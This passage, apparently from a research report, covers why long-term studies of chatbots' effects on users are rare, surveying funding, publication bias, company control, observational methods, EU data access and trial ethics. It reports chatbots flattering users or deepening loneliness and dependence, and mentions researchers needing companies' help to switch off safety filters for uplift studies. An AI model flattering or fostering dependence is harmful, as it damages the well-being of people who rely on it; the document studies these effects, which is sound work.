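Philanthropic funders have also spread small amounts of money across a wide range of projects. In 2023 the foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, asked for proposals on the real-world effects of systems built from language models. Its *Request for Proposals* put randomized trials first among its suggested projects, ahead of opinion polls, interviews and expert forecasts. Its two example trials measured how quickly programmers could set up a web server and how well consultants did a set of tasks, both of which take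 hours. The foundation closed the call in May 2024 after awarding $2 million, not much more than the cost of Active Site's eight-week trial alone. Some of the money went to a panel of forecasters.

*The AI Century Study*, the most ambitious plan for a long study, announces that the American Institutes for Research (AIR) will follow children and their families across the United States for 100 years, using surveys, interviews and records of education, employment and health. AIR is paying for the start from its own funds, so it doesn't have to fit the study into another funder's grant. It expects to bring in other funders over time, possibly including companies, and promises to disclose them and keep control of the research. But the study won't assign anyone to use or avoid AI, so it will be hard to separate AI's effects from other differences between families.

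Funders rarely announce how long individual studies will run, so their announcements don't show how much of the money goes to studies of more than three months. They do show that health research is the field that has paid for long studies. The year-long trial of Rosie grew out of a project with a $3.7 million grant from the US National Institutes of Health, which also renewed the ABCD study of adolescents for seven years. OpenAI's two grant programmes on mental health and teenagers total $7 million, about as much as that renewal provides every two months.

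### Release dates, grant lengths and careers

A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, according to the METR post discussed earlier. This estimate comes from someone who has run a trial for use in AI policy, not from company records, but it fits how often new models appear. The short window explains why nobody runs a six-month trial before a release, but not why companies publish so few long trials afterward, when millions of people are using the product and the company could follow some of them for as long as it liked.

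A plausible explanation is that a company gains little from such a trial. A bad result may invite lawsuits or regulation, and a good one describes a model the company has probably replaced. This is inferred from the company's position, and showing that it influenced decisions would take internal documents or testimony about trials that staff proposed and managers rejected.

The limits that grants impose are easier to document, since funders publish many of their terms. Let $G$ be the length of a grant and $s$, $r$ and $a$ the months needed for setting up, recruiting and analysing. The longest exposure that every participant can complete is

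$$e = G - s - r - a.$$

If a team with a 12-month grant spends three months designing the study and getting ethics approval, two recruiting and two analysing the data, it has five months left for the experiment and any follow-up. Three months of preparation may be optimistic for a new kind of study, since Active Site's team needed over a year of work for an eight-week trial. A team can apply for another grant to continue, but if that application fails, the team loses the later measurements that were the reason for starting.

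Academics face pressure to publish often. Majumdar's *Why AI Built to Help Gets Shelved* summarises interviews with 26 researchers who build AI for purposes such as public health and conservation. The work was slow and often led to a single paper after two years in the field. One participant said that months of engineering with no clear route to a paper were a serious obstacle for a PhD student. Projects also suffered when students graduated or grants ran out. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers were building AI tools, not running trials of chatbots. But a long trial has the same drawback for a doctoral student, who might spend most of a degree waiting for one result.

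Reviewers may also ask a team to test other models, which in a human trial means recruiting new participants. Paskov and colleagues report this concern from one interview and don't say how often journals reject trials because the models are old. If editors routinely accept trials of older models, fear of rejection may be deterring researchers more than actual rejections are.

### Why studies stay unpublished or lack detail

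Interviewees expected three of the 16 uplift studies in Paskov and colleagues' sample to remain unpublished for commercial or security reasons. The security concern is clearest in biology, where a full account of novices' mistakes, and of which model advice corrected them, could help someone trying to make a weapon. A company may also want to keep a result from competitors, or avoid revealing how a model behaved before the company added safeguards.

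Other studies appear in so little detail that readers can't interpret them. AI companies often report uplift results in *model cards*, also called system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that model cards often don't show what participants did, or whether they had a day or a week to do it. Paskov and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as an example of a published result that omits important details for safety reasons. When companies leave out the length of their studies, outsiders can't count how many long ones they have run.

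Researchers who work with a company may also need its agreement before they publish. One interviewee said that a contract can guarantee the right to publish, but Paskov and colleagues note that researchers' ability to negotiate such a contract depends on how much they rely on the developer. A team that needs a company's unreleased model, or its help in switching off safety filters, is much less able to refuse bad terms than a professor with an open-weight model and a public grant.

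OpenAI's terms differ between programmes. Researchers with a grant to study teenagers must give the company a final report, and OpenAI strongly encourages them to publish but doesn't require it. In its Economic Research Exchange, a programme for joint research on AI's economic effects, OpenAI promises researchers independence in design and analysis but requires that "external publication or public use of findings will be coordinated with OpenAI". Coordination might mean only a privacy check or an agreed date, but it could also mean a long delay, and a researcher would need to know which before signing.

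Optional publication can bias the evidence even if every study is sound. Suppose a chatbot raises loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, and many teams each run a trial with 200 people per group. By chance their estimates will vary around 0.10 with a standard error of about 0.10. If only the half of the trials with the lowest estimates were published, the average published effect would be

$$0.10 - 0.10\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.02.$$

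The published trials would make the harm look a fifth of its true size. This could happen without anyone falsifying anything or suppressing a paper, if teams with unwelcome results took longer to agree on the wording with their sponsor. Published trials can also overstate the harm if journals prefer alarming results.

OpenAI's criteria for the teen grants include a project's ability to produce trustworthy findings, whether or not they favour AI companies. SmarterArticles calls this criterion admirable but says it also sums up the problem, because OpenAI judges whether projects meet it. A panel of the company's experts and advisers selects the projects. It may prefer research involving ChatGPT, and it considers how well a proposal complements OpenAI's own research. The company could therefore influence which questions get studied without interfering in any study it funds.

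### How long results take to appear

A study loses some of its value between the last measurement and publication. The delay varies a lot:

| Study | Data collection | Published | Delay after the last data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues' trial with software developers | February–June 2025 | July 2025 | About 1 month |
| Active Site's trial with laboratory novices | June–August 2025 | February 2026 | About 6 months |
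| Year-long trial of Rosie | October 2023 to about December 2025 | 2026 | Less than a year |
| Facebook and Instagram trial of chronological feeds | September–December 2020 | July 2023 | About 31 months |

Becker and colleagues first released their results as a preprint, before peer review, and so did Active Site's researchers. The other two trials appeared in journals. Preprints are the simplest way to shorten the delay, but readers have to judge the work without reviewers' help, and journalists may report an error before anyone catches it.

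Most of the wait for a long trial's results comes before the last measurement. The first mothers joined the Rosie trial more than two years before its results came out. Faster publication would have shortened that wait only slightly, but it would have brought the Facebook results forward by years.

The models in a trial age during both periods. When Active Site's results appeared, OpenAI's o3 was ten months old and GPT-5 was six months old. A trial with two months of recruitment, a year of use and six months of analysis would take 20 months. At the recent pace, the lead in Epoch AI's index would change about 12 times in that span. These are examples, not an average for the field. Calculating an average would require recording the release date of every model tested in published human trials and comparing it with the date of the paper.

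### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram studies

Social media research offers a precedent for large experiments that a company and outside academics run together. Before the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook, now Meta, agreed to work with 17 academics led by Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University. In one experiment, they gave consenting users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one for three months. In another, they paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election. Outside researchers could hardly have run the first experiment without Meta, because only the company could change the feed.

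The partners set rules to protect the academics' independence. Meta paid the costs of the research but did not pay the academics. The academics registered their analysis plans before seeing the data, and the lead academics had the final say over the papers' content. These rules made it hard for Meta to suppress an unwelcome result or to change the analysis to get a better one.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. In *Science* in 2023, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not recommend it as a model for future work. He called the arrangement "independence by permission" because Meta's employees handled the raw data and knew far more than the academics about what data existed, which gave the company influence over the questions the academics could ask.

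The registered plans and the academics' control over the text are good reasons to doubt that Meta shaped the findings. They don't resolve Wagner's point about the questions, because researchers can't register a plan to analyse data they have never heard of. The same problem would arise with a chatbot company. If its software already flagged users who seemed distressed, academics unaware of this would not think to ask whether those users got worse.

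In a later dispute about version drift, also in *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election to reduce misinformation. The comparison group therefore saw an unusual version of the feed for part of the experiment. Random assignment still made the comparison fair for those months, but the result may not hold for the algorithm Meta uses at other times. Outside partners in an AI trial would need a contractual right to hear about such changes as they happen.

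### Ways to fund long studies and get them published

The METR post suggests that AI companies could pool money for trials. A similar pool already exists for research on making AI systems follow human intentions. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that the Alignment Project combines money from several governments with contributions from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI's $7.5 million equals about a fifth of the first round of awards. Grants in the next round will range from £50,000 to £1 million.

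With pooled funding, no single company can stop a study by withdrawing, and researchers can compare several companies' products. Paskov and colleagues point out that no single organisation has much reason to pay for such comparisons. Pooling does less to counter interests the companies share. All of them might prefer a study of how AI helps lonely people to one of how it makes people lonely, so someone else should choose the projects. The researchers would still depend on each company to keep its model unchanged during the trial.

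The METR post also suggests that AI safety institutes could run trials. As public bodies, they may be better placed than companies to choose the questions, and they can handle sensitive results without publishing everything. But governments change their priorities, and an institute whose funding favours national security may not keep paying for a trial of companionship. A long trial would be safer if its funder committed the full cost at the start, or paid for a pilot and guaranteed the rest if recruitment and dropout met agreed targets. Starting with a pilot is practical, as the Rosie team did so before its year-long trial.

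Anthropic wants recipients of its new grants to share what they learn at milestones, because early evidence may be more useful than an answer that comes too late. A team running a year-long trial could report results after one, three and six months. This would suit policymakers, but participants who read that a chatbot seems to make people lonelier may use it less or answer the next survey differently. The team could instead publish early figures on recruitment, use and dropout, and give interim results on harm only to an independent committee that can stop the trial.

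The most direct remedy for selective publication is a *registered report*, a paper that a journal accepts in principle after reviewing the plan and before the researchers collect any data. The journal then publishes the result, whatever it is, if the team followed the plan. Reviewers also have to raise any objections to the choice of model before the trial, when the team can still change it. Reviewing the plan takes time, though, and a model named in it may be out of date by the time the trial starts. The plan could instead give a rule for choosing the model, such as testing whichever version is the default on the first day of recruitment.

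A journal's promise to publish is of little use if the sponsor can block the paper. The grant contract should therefore give researchers the right to publish after a fixed period, such as 60 days. During that period, the company may check the paper for private or dangerous information but may not object to its conclusions. OpenAI could easily add this term to its teen grants, since it already encourages recipients to publish.

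Where security is a real concern, researchers can publish part of a study and restrict the rest. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed that advisory boards of scientists and security experts decide which details are dangerous. They also proposed *tiered access*, which lets approved readers see more than the public does. In a biology trial, the exact protocols and the models' most useful advice might go only to approved readers. The trial's length, the size of each group, the number of dropouts and the model versions would seldom help an attacker, and companies could include them in every model card now.

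## Observing ordinary use instead of running an experiment

Researchers can avoid much of the cost of a long trial by running an *observational study*, which follows people who chose for themselves whether and how to use AI. It can run for years because participants carry on as they would have anyway. It can include people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day, and people who would never join a trial that might take the chatbot away. Its data can also help build a surrogate index.

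Mitchell and colleagues point out that people in trials talk to chatbots at scheduled times, while most users do so for their own purposes and when they feel like it. Schwartz and colleagues recommend field testing because testers who try to provoke failures can find out what might go wrong, but measuring how often it does requires observing regular use.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* that randomly assigning people to an AI companion is neither practical nor ethical. That claim is too strong for short studies, since Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned people to use Replika for three weeks, but it is more plausible for studies of a year or longer.

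The drawback of observation is that people who choose to use a chatbot differ from people who don't. A one-off survey can't separate those differences from the chatbot's effects. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older people in Guangzhou, China, who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't. The chatbots may have helped, or more sociable people may have been quicker to try them. Among those who used AI for companionship, the more emotionally dependent were lonelier, but either could have caused the other.

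### The 12-month loneliness panel

Surveying the same people several times helps establish what came first. Folk and Dunn (2026) did this over 12 months in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*. Half of the 2,149 participants lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. They answered up to four surveys, four months apart, on how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as company or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt. Between 26% and 30% reported some social use in each survey.

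People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to report more social chatbot use in the next. People whose use had increased also tended to report more isolation four months later. Folk and Dunn suggest that loneliness may lead people to chatbots, which may then make the loneliness worse. They urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

A finding like this depends on separating change within a person from differences between people. Suppose Ana usually scores 6 out of 10 for loneliness and talks to a chatbot five days a week, while Ben usually scores 3 and talks to one once a week. Comparing Ana with Ben would link chatbot use to loneliness even if using a chatbot had never affected how lonely either of them felt. A within-person analysis compares Ana only with herself, testing whether she scores above her usual 6 at the next survey if she uses the chatbot every day for a few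 months.

A common way to do this is the *random-intercept cross-lagged panel model*, which splits each answer into the person's usual level and a deviation from it. Let $u_{i,t}$ be how far person $i$'s chatbot use at survey $t$ is above or below that person's usual level, and $\ell_{i,t}$ the same for loneliness. The model estimates

$$\ell_{i,t} = a\,\ell_{i,t-1} + b\,u_{i,t-1} + \varepsilon_{i,t},$$

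$$u_{i,t} = c\,u_{i,t-1} + d\,\ell_{i,t-1} + \eta_{i,t},$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are whatever the model leaves unexplained. If $b$ is positive, unusually heavy use tends to come before unusual loneliness. If $d$ is positive, unusual loneliness tends to come before unusually heavy use. Ana's usual level drops out of both equations, and so does the influence of anything about her that stays the same all year, such as shyness.

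Changes in people's lives during the year can still bias the model's estimates. If Ana falls out with her sister, she may talk to the chatbot more this month and feel lonelier for the rest of the year, even if the chatbot has no effect on her. Folk and Dunn asked about major events, including moving house, break-ups, new relationships and becoming a parent, but researchers can't adjust for events they didn't ask about.

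Errors in people's answers can also make events appear in the wrong order. Suppose Ana is lonelier than usual and is already using the chatbot more because of it, but she still rates her loneliness at her usual 6. At the next survey she reports an 8. In the data, her chatbot use rises before her loneliness, although the loneliness came first. Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question, which is usually noisier than a longer questionnaire. On their broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a later loss of connection.

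In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn offers another explanation for the difference. Social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves than passing feelings of isolation, so she would expect chatbots to affect it less. That is reasonable, but the difference could also be noise. Repeating the study with a longer measure of emotional isolation would help decide between the two explanations.

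The same article describes an experiment in which Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned students to talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to another student or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot reduced it no more than the journal did. This supports the view that chatbots are a poor substitute for people, but it doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier.

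The panel also lost participants, and only 979 people, fewer than half, completed all four surveys. The surveys could have missed effects that began and ended in the four months between them.

### A year before and a year after Replika

Yuan and colleagues studied what people had already written in public instead of surveying them. They looked for Reddit users who had posted phrases such as "my Replika" in a forum about the chatbot. They then collected everything those users had written on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in any Replika forum, and used software to estimate what share of the posts showed signs of loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts.

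The researchers compared 1,984 Replika users with three groups: 5,849 people who posted in forums about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, 5,657 who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and 6,770 who posted about films or cute animals. To make the groups alike, they matched people with similar *propensity scores*. A person's score is the estimated probability that they were a Replika user, given how often they posted, which words they used and how distressed they sounded in the year before.

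Similar people still differ somewhat at the start, so researchers subtract one group's change from the other's. This method is called *difference-in-differences*. Here is an invented example, with the number of lonely posts per 1,000:

| Group | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika users | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Matched non-users | 38 | 43 | +5 |

The estimated effect is

$$(52 - 40) - (43 - 38) = 12 - 5 = 7$$

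extra lonely posts per 1,000. Subtracting the year before removes fixed differences between the groups, and subtracting the non-users' change removes anything that affected everyone, such as a gloomy winter.

The result is correct only if, without Replika, both groups would have changed by the same amount. If $Y(0)$ is a person's rate of lonely posts without Replika, this *parallel trends* assumption is

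$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{after}}(0) - Y_{\text{before}}(0) \mid \text{user}] = \mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{after}}(0) - Y_{\text{before}}(0) \mid \text{non-user}].$$

Yuan and colleagues checked whether the writing of Replika users and the comparison group changed in similar ways in the year before the users started using the chatbot. But no test can show what those users would have written in the following year without it.

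The study found that signs of loneliness rose more among Replika users than in each of the other groups, by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points, or about five posts in 1,000. For signs of suicidal thoughts, the difference was 0.61 to 1.39 points. Replika users also wrote more about relationships with other people, which Yuan and colleagues count as a benefit.

There is good reason to doubt that the trends would have been parallel. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* says that people interviewed for the study often turned to AI companions when they were lonely, grieving or going through a break-up. If break-ups had added an average of 5 lonely posts per 1,000 among the Replika users in the invented example, and the matched non-users had no break-ups, Replika would account for only 2 of the estimated 7.

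The matching may have produced part of the gap. On the scale that Yuan and colleagues use for average changes, lonely language barely rose among Replika users (+0.03) and fell in all three comparison groups (by 0.30 to 0.47). Most of the difference seems to come from the comparison groups sounding less lonely. One possible reason is that most Reddit users sound less lonely than Replika users, so the researchers had to match Replika users with people who had sounded unusually lonely that year. Some of those people were probably having a bad year. Suppose they wrote 40 lonely posts per 1,000 that year and 32 the next, as their lives returned to normal, while the Replika users stayed at 40. Subtracting their change from the Replika users' change would give an effect of $0 - (-8) = 8$, even if Replika had no effect.

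The start of exposure is also unclear. Someone may have used Replika for months before posting in a forum about it, so the "before" year would include some of the chatbot's effect. Others may have joined a forum because something went wrong. Yuan and colleagues mention that many users were distressed when Replika abruptly lost its erotic role-play feature. For anyone who first posted about that, the measured change would include the effect of losing the feature as well as the effect of using the chatbot.

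Part of the change in language could also come from where people were posting. Only posts from after someone joined a Replika forum could include posts in that forum, so unless the researchers left those forums out, they may have picked up people writing about companionship in a place meant for it. The software that detected loneliness misclassified about one post in ten in tests, and a small change in the subjects people wrote about could produce a difference of five in 1,000. A simple check would be to count lonely posts only in forums that people used in both years.

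Aalto University presents the study as one of the first large-scale, long-term causal examinations of AI companions, but the researchers write in the paper that it can't establish true causality. They also interviewed 18 users of AI companions. One no longer saw a need for friends, because Replika was enough. Such accounts suggest how an AI companion could make someone lonelier, but they don't show how common that is, because the researchers recruited the interviewees from online communities for these products.

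### The AI Century Study

Neither study could measure people before they had any contact with AI. A *cohort study*, which recruits a group and follows it for years, could do so if it started with young children. This is a strong argument for AIR's planned AI Century Study, which is to begin with what AIR calls the first generation of "AI-native" children. The study will recruit families from places with very different access to technology and examine changes within individuals, between stages of life and across generations. As of August 2026, AIR's public description of the study still put data collection in the future and included no sample size or start date.

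AIR doesn't intend the study to evaluate any particular AI product, which is sensible for a 100-year study, since few of today's products will last that long. But if two children both "use AI every day", one might use a homework tutor and the other a companion chatbot, with quite different effects. To learn anything about a type of system, researchers would have to record which products children used, for what and for how long, and keep updating their questions.

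Researchers who follow a single group of children born around the same time can't separate the effects of growing up from those of the spread of AI. If the children are lonelier at 15 than they were at eight, the cause might be adolescence or seven years of changes in AI. They could also recruit a new group of eight-year-olds every few years and compare children of the same age in different years. That would separate the effects of AI from those of age, but not from those of everything else that had changed.

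Comparing places with different levels of access could help, although areas with good internet connections also tend to be richer. Chance differences in policy would allow a more useful comparison, for example if similar school districts adopted an AI tutor in different years. AIR would need to have measured the children before their schools adopted the tutor, which a cohort study already under way could do without knowing in advance which schools would go first.

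### A public record of what chatbots answered

To explain a change in people, researchers may need to know what an AI system was telling those people at the time. They usually can't find this out later, because a chatbot's answers change and researchers can't go back and question last year's version. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Metaxa and Engler (2026) propose asking AI models the same political questions every day or every week and keeping the answers. To find out whether chatbots had affected turnout at an election, for instance, researchers would need to know what the chatbots had said about voting before it.

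Metaxa and Engler give four reasons why a single test isn't enough:

- A model's answers vary by chance as well as with updates.
- Many answers disappear, for example when someone closes a search page or uses ChatGPT without logging in.
- The same model can behave differently in different products, because the filters and other software around it differ.
- Chatbots increasingly adapt to each user by remembering earlier conversations.

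AI Watchman, a working example from Metaxa's research group, tests weekly whether models refuse to discuss social issues. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes the system, which uses more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics. According to Metaxa and Engler, GPT-5 seemed to refuse more prompts about abortion in September 2025, while Texas was debating a law on abortion medication, and went back to normal a week later. They don't claim the debate caused the change.

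They recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. If a model refuses a prompt 30% of the time, the rate measured from 20 repeats will still typically be off by about 10 percentage points. A system that checks 421 topics at the usual 5% threshold will report about 21 false changes a week for each model. A jump that disappears after a week could easily be one of them, so it would be wise to repeat the prompts within a day or two of any apparent change.

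This repetition is expensive. Asking one prompt for each of 3,000 pages 20 times a week produces about 3.1 million answers a year for a single model. Metaxa and Engler want AI companies to offer researchers cheaper access, and foundations and universities to share the infrastructure. They also want legal protection for researchers, because some social media companies have sued them.

The archive would need different questions for studying emotional harm. Researchers could send each chatbot a fixed set of messages written as if by someone upset with a friend, and record how often it simply agrees. If one chatbot became much more agreeable in March and a similar one didn't, researchers could compare how loneliness changed among the two chatbots' users, using the same subtraction as in the Replika study. They would need a survey panel that already recorded which chatbot each person used.

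The main weakness of such an archive is that it can miss the effects of a chatbot's memory of its user. A chatbot may answer a new account quite differently from someone who has confided in it for a year.

### Usage logs and donated conversations

AI companies keep records of conversations, called *usage logs*, which contain the answers people actually received. Companies can study these without recruiting anyone. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* reports that OpenAI's companion study to Fang and colleagues' trial protected users' privacy by using automated classifiers to search more than three million conversations for emotional cues. The study also surveyed 4,076 users about their feelings towards ChatGPT, including whether they considered it a friend, and compared heavy users with others.

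Logs record use precisely but don't measure its effects. If someone talked to ChatGPT every night for six months and then stopped, researchers couldn't tell from the logs whether that person had made friends, changed to another chatbot or become too ill to use it. The survey is important for this reason, but its comparison of heavy users with others has the same weakness as the one in Fang and colleagues' trial. Outside researchers also can't check a company's classifiers without access to some of the conversations.

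Users can provide that access through *data donation*, in which they download their conversation history and give researchers a copy. This avoids part of the problem Metaxa and Engler describe, since the history contains the answers that one person received, including any influence of memory. It can also give the date of first use, which Yuan and colleagues had to guess from forum posts. Researchers could recruit people today and reconstruct two years of exposure, but they couldn't measure how lonely those people were two years ago.

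Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research that combined users' conversations with measures of their well-being. Users who had few people around them and sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being, though this link doesn't show whether the lower well-being or the chatbot use came first. PhillyVoice reports that just under 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but more than 80% of the transcripts centred on emotional and social support. The transcripts may have come from only some of the users, but a gap that large suggests that asking people why they use a chatbot is a poor substitute for looking at what they talk about.

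People who donate their conversations may differ from those who don't. Someone ashamed of how much they depend on a chatbot will probably keep the history private or delete the worst parts before donating it. One of Yuan and colleagues' interviewees had checked whether his conversations were linked to his account, because he didn't want anything traceable. Even when Zhao and colleagues asked only for usage records, some participants declined.

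Conversations also contain private information about people who haven't agreed to take part in the study, such as a friend going through a divorce. Researchers can reduce the privacy risk by giving participants software that analyses the conversations on their own computers and sends back only scores, such as the number of messages about loneliness each week. But if the software makes mistakes, the researchers won't have the text they need to correct them.

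### Whether EU law opens ChatGPT's data

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) may give researchers a way to get data without the company's goodwill. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. According to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, ChatGPT is the first AI assistant to be designated this way, and the maximum fine is 6% of a company's annual worldwide turnover.

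Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two kinds of access to data. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request data to study "systemic risks" and whether the company is doing enough about them. These risks include harm to users' mental well-being, so a study of loneliness or dependence could qualify. AlgorithmWatch is already using this access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Article 40(12) covers researchers who haven't been vetted, but only for publicly accessible data, which will be of little help in studying private conversations.

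It is also unsettled whether Article 40(4) covers those conversations. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of the search function in the EU, and Vermeulen and Lemoine note that this is only part of ChatGPT's use there. They compare the case with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. But the Act also requires companies to assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for including the chat function. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission can investigate such systems "where applicable".

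The first requests in 2027 should therefore show how useful the law is to researchers who study companionship. Asking a chatbot for comfort often doesn't trigger a web search. If the Commission or a court decides that the law covers only searches, researchers will get data on how ChatGPT selects and cites news, but will have to rely on donated data for everything else.

The same decision designated Reddit as a very large online platform. Article 40(12) covers public posts, so studies like the one on Replika may become easier to repeat and check, whatever happens with ChatGPT.

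Even with full access to the logs, researchers would have no measure of loneliness. They could get one by surveying a panel of users every few months and asking permission to link the answers to each person's records. Article 40 covers only data that a company already holds, so researchers would still need OpenAI's agreement to randomize the order of a phased rollout.

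## Risk to participants, and simulated users as a substitute

Even if a company agrees to randomize its users, researchers must still decide what they may expose people to. If they suspect that a chatbot harms users gradually, they can learn more from a longer trial, but only by letting the harm happen to participants.

Suppose a flattering chatbot raises the share of users who are depressed from 8% to 9% after a month and to 13% after a year. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a one-month trial needs about 12,200 people per group and a year-long trial about 590. The one-month trial would cause about 120 extra cases of depression and the year-long trial about 30. But in the year-long trial, each person given the flattering chatbot faces an added risk of 5 percentage points instead of 1, and may be ill for longer. An ethics committee has to consider the risk to each participant,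 so the lower total may not persuade it to approve the longer trial.

### Whether experts are uncertain which arm is better

Medicine has a well-known test for such decisions. In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued that doctors may randomly assign patients to treatments if the expert community is uncertain which is better, even if an individual doctor has a hunch. He called this uncertainty *clinical equipoise*. When it exists, no patient has to give up a treatment that experts already know is better.

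A six-month trial of a deliberately sycophantic chatbot would probably fail this test. Experts may disagree about how much harm it would do, but few would expect it to be better for people than an impartial one, and the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues already suggests it is worse. A trial that fails the test might still be justified, because the participants aren't patients forgoing a treatment, and ethics committees also weigh a study's risks against what researchers could learn from it. These reasons can justify three weeks of mild effects, but they are much weaker for a trial designed to find out whether people become dependent or delusional. A trial of a warm chatbot would be easier to defend, since experts disagree about whether warmth helps lonely people.

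When a study tests a product that participants already use, those who carry on as before face no more exposure than they would have without the study. Researchers could leave half of the participants with their usual chatbot and give the other half a less sycophantic version, so nobody would get a version that the researchers expect to be worse than their usual one. But, like a deactivation experiment, this design could miss harm that has already set in. Researchers who see a participant deteriorating also have a duty to respond, even if they did not cause the decline.

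Studies of misuse can often avoid the danger by changing the task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends *proxy tasks*, which require similar abilities to a dangerous task but are safe to attempt. Active Site's novices, for example, worked with low-risk materials. It is harder to find a safe proxy for becoming dependent on a companion chatbot, because the harm is the change in the participant.

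### Monitoring boards, stopping rules and exclusions

Long medical trials often have an *independent monitoring board*, outside experts who compare the arms during the trial and can recommend stopping it. The researchers usually don't see these comparisons, so early results can't influence their work. A board costs money and needs frequent data. If participants answer a survey only every three months, a harm could go unnoticed for that long. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that the medical standards SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI assume well-established regulatory oversight. A team studying an ordinary chatbot may have to arrange much of that oversight itself.

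*Stopping rules*, set before the trial, specify how strong the evidence of harm must be for the board to stop it. A board that checked a harmless chatbot five times at the usual 5% threshold would have about a 14% chance of a false alarm. Most rules therefore require stronger evidence at early checks, which leaves participants exposed to a harmful chatbot for longer.

Trials that stop early also tend to exaggerate the effect. Suppose a chatbot raises loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations, and the board checks the results halfway through, with data from 200 people per group. A common rule would stop the trial only if the measured difference was at least 0.28. About one trial in five would reach that figure by chance, and each of those would overstate the harm by at least 40%. Stopping early would also leave the effects of longer use unknown.

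Researchers can also set a rule for individuals, such as withdrawing the chatbot from anyone whose depression score passes a threshold. This protects participants but limits the harm the trial can measure, because people who are getting worse stop using the chatbot. Researchers can lose less information by counting each withdrawal as an outcome and continuing to survey those people.

The simplest protection is to exclude vulnerable people from the start, but they may be the ones a chatbot harms most. Imagine that 5% of users are vulnerable, and that a chatbot raises the yearly risk of a crisis by 4 percentage points among them and by 0.1 points among everyone else. The average increase across all users is

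$$0.05 \times 4 + 0.95 \times 0.1 \approx 0.3 \text{ points}.$$

A trial that excluded vulnerable people would find an increase of 0.1 points, a third of the true average. Researchers could instead include them under closer supervision, or assign them only to versions expected to be at least as safe as the ones they already use.

The published chatbot trials kept exposure low, at a few minutes a day in several cases, which limits both the danger and what researchers can learn. Fang and colleagues also watched for extreme use. Guingrich and Graziano checked on participants every day, but to confirm that they had done their assigned task rather than to see whether they were well. Heinz and colleagues went further in their four-week trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, published in 2025. Staff monitored the chatbot's messages and contacted participants when they saw a safety problem. Doing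 the same for thousands of people over a year would be expensive and would require staff to read many private conversations.

### Privacy over months of conversation

Someone who agrees to share their conversations in January can't know what they will want to tell the chatbot in June. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend *dynamic consent*, in which participants can change their data-sharing permissions during the study. But if participants withdraw permission after a bad month, the study may lose the data that matter most for evaluating safety.

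Mitchell and colleagues also suggest *local differential privacy*, in which software on a participant's device adds random noise to the data before sending them. For example, the software might report truthfully half the time whether someone has mentioned suicidal thoughts, and otherwise answer yes or no at random. If 40 of 1,000 participants had mentioned such thoughts, the researchers would receive about 270 positive reports. They could work out that the true rate was about 4%, but only about 30 of the reports would come from people who had mentioned such thoughts. Because of the noise, the researchers couldn't tell which reports those were, so they couldn't contact the people at risk. Software that detected a crisis and offered help on the device itself could protect both privacy and safety, if it was accurate enough.

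### How researchers simulate a user over weeks

Simulated users avoid most of these problems, because a language model playing a suicidal person can't come to harm. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, simulated people with alcohol use disorder over courses of up to four weekly therapy sessions. The process works as follows:

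1. The researchers write a persona with an age, a job, a drinking history and a level of readiness to change.
2. They give the persona starting scores from 1 to 5 on ten psychological states, such as hopelessness and craving.
3. After each message from the AI therapist, the model playing the patient interprets the message in light of the persona's beliefs, updates the scores and writes a reply.
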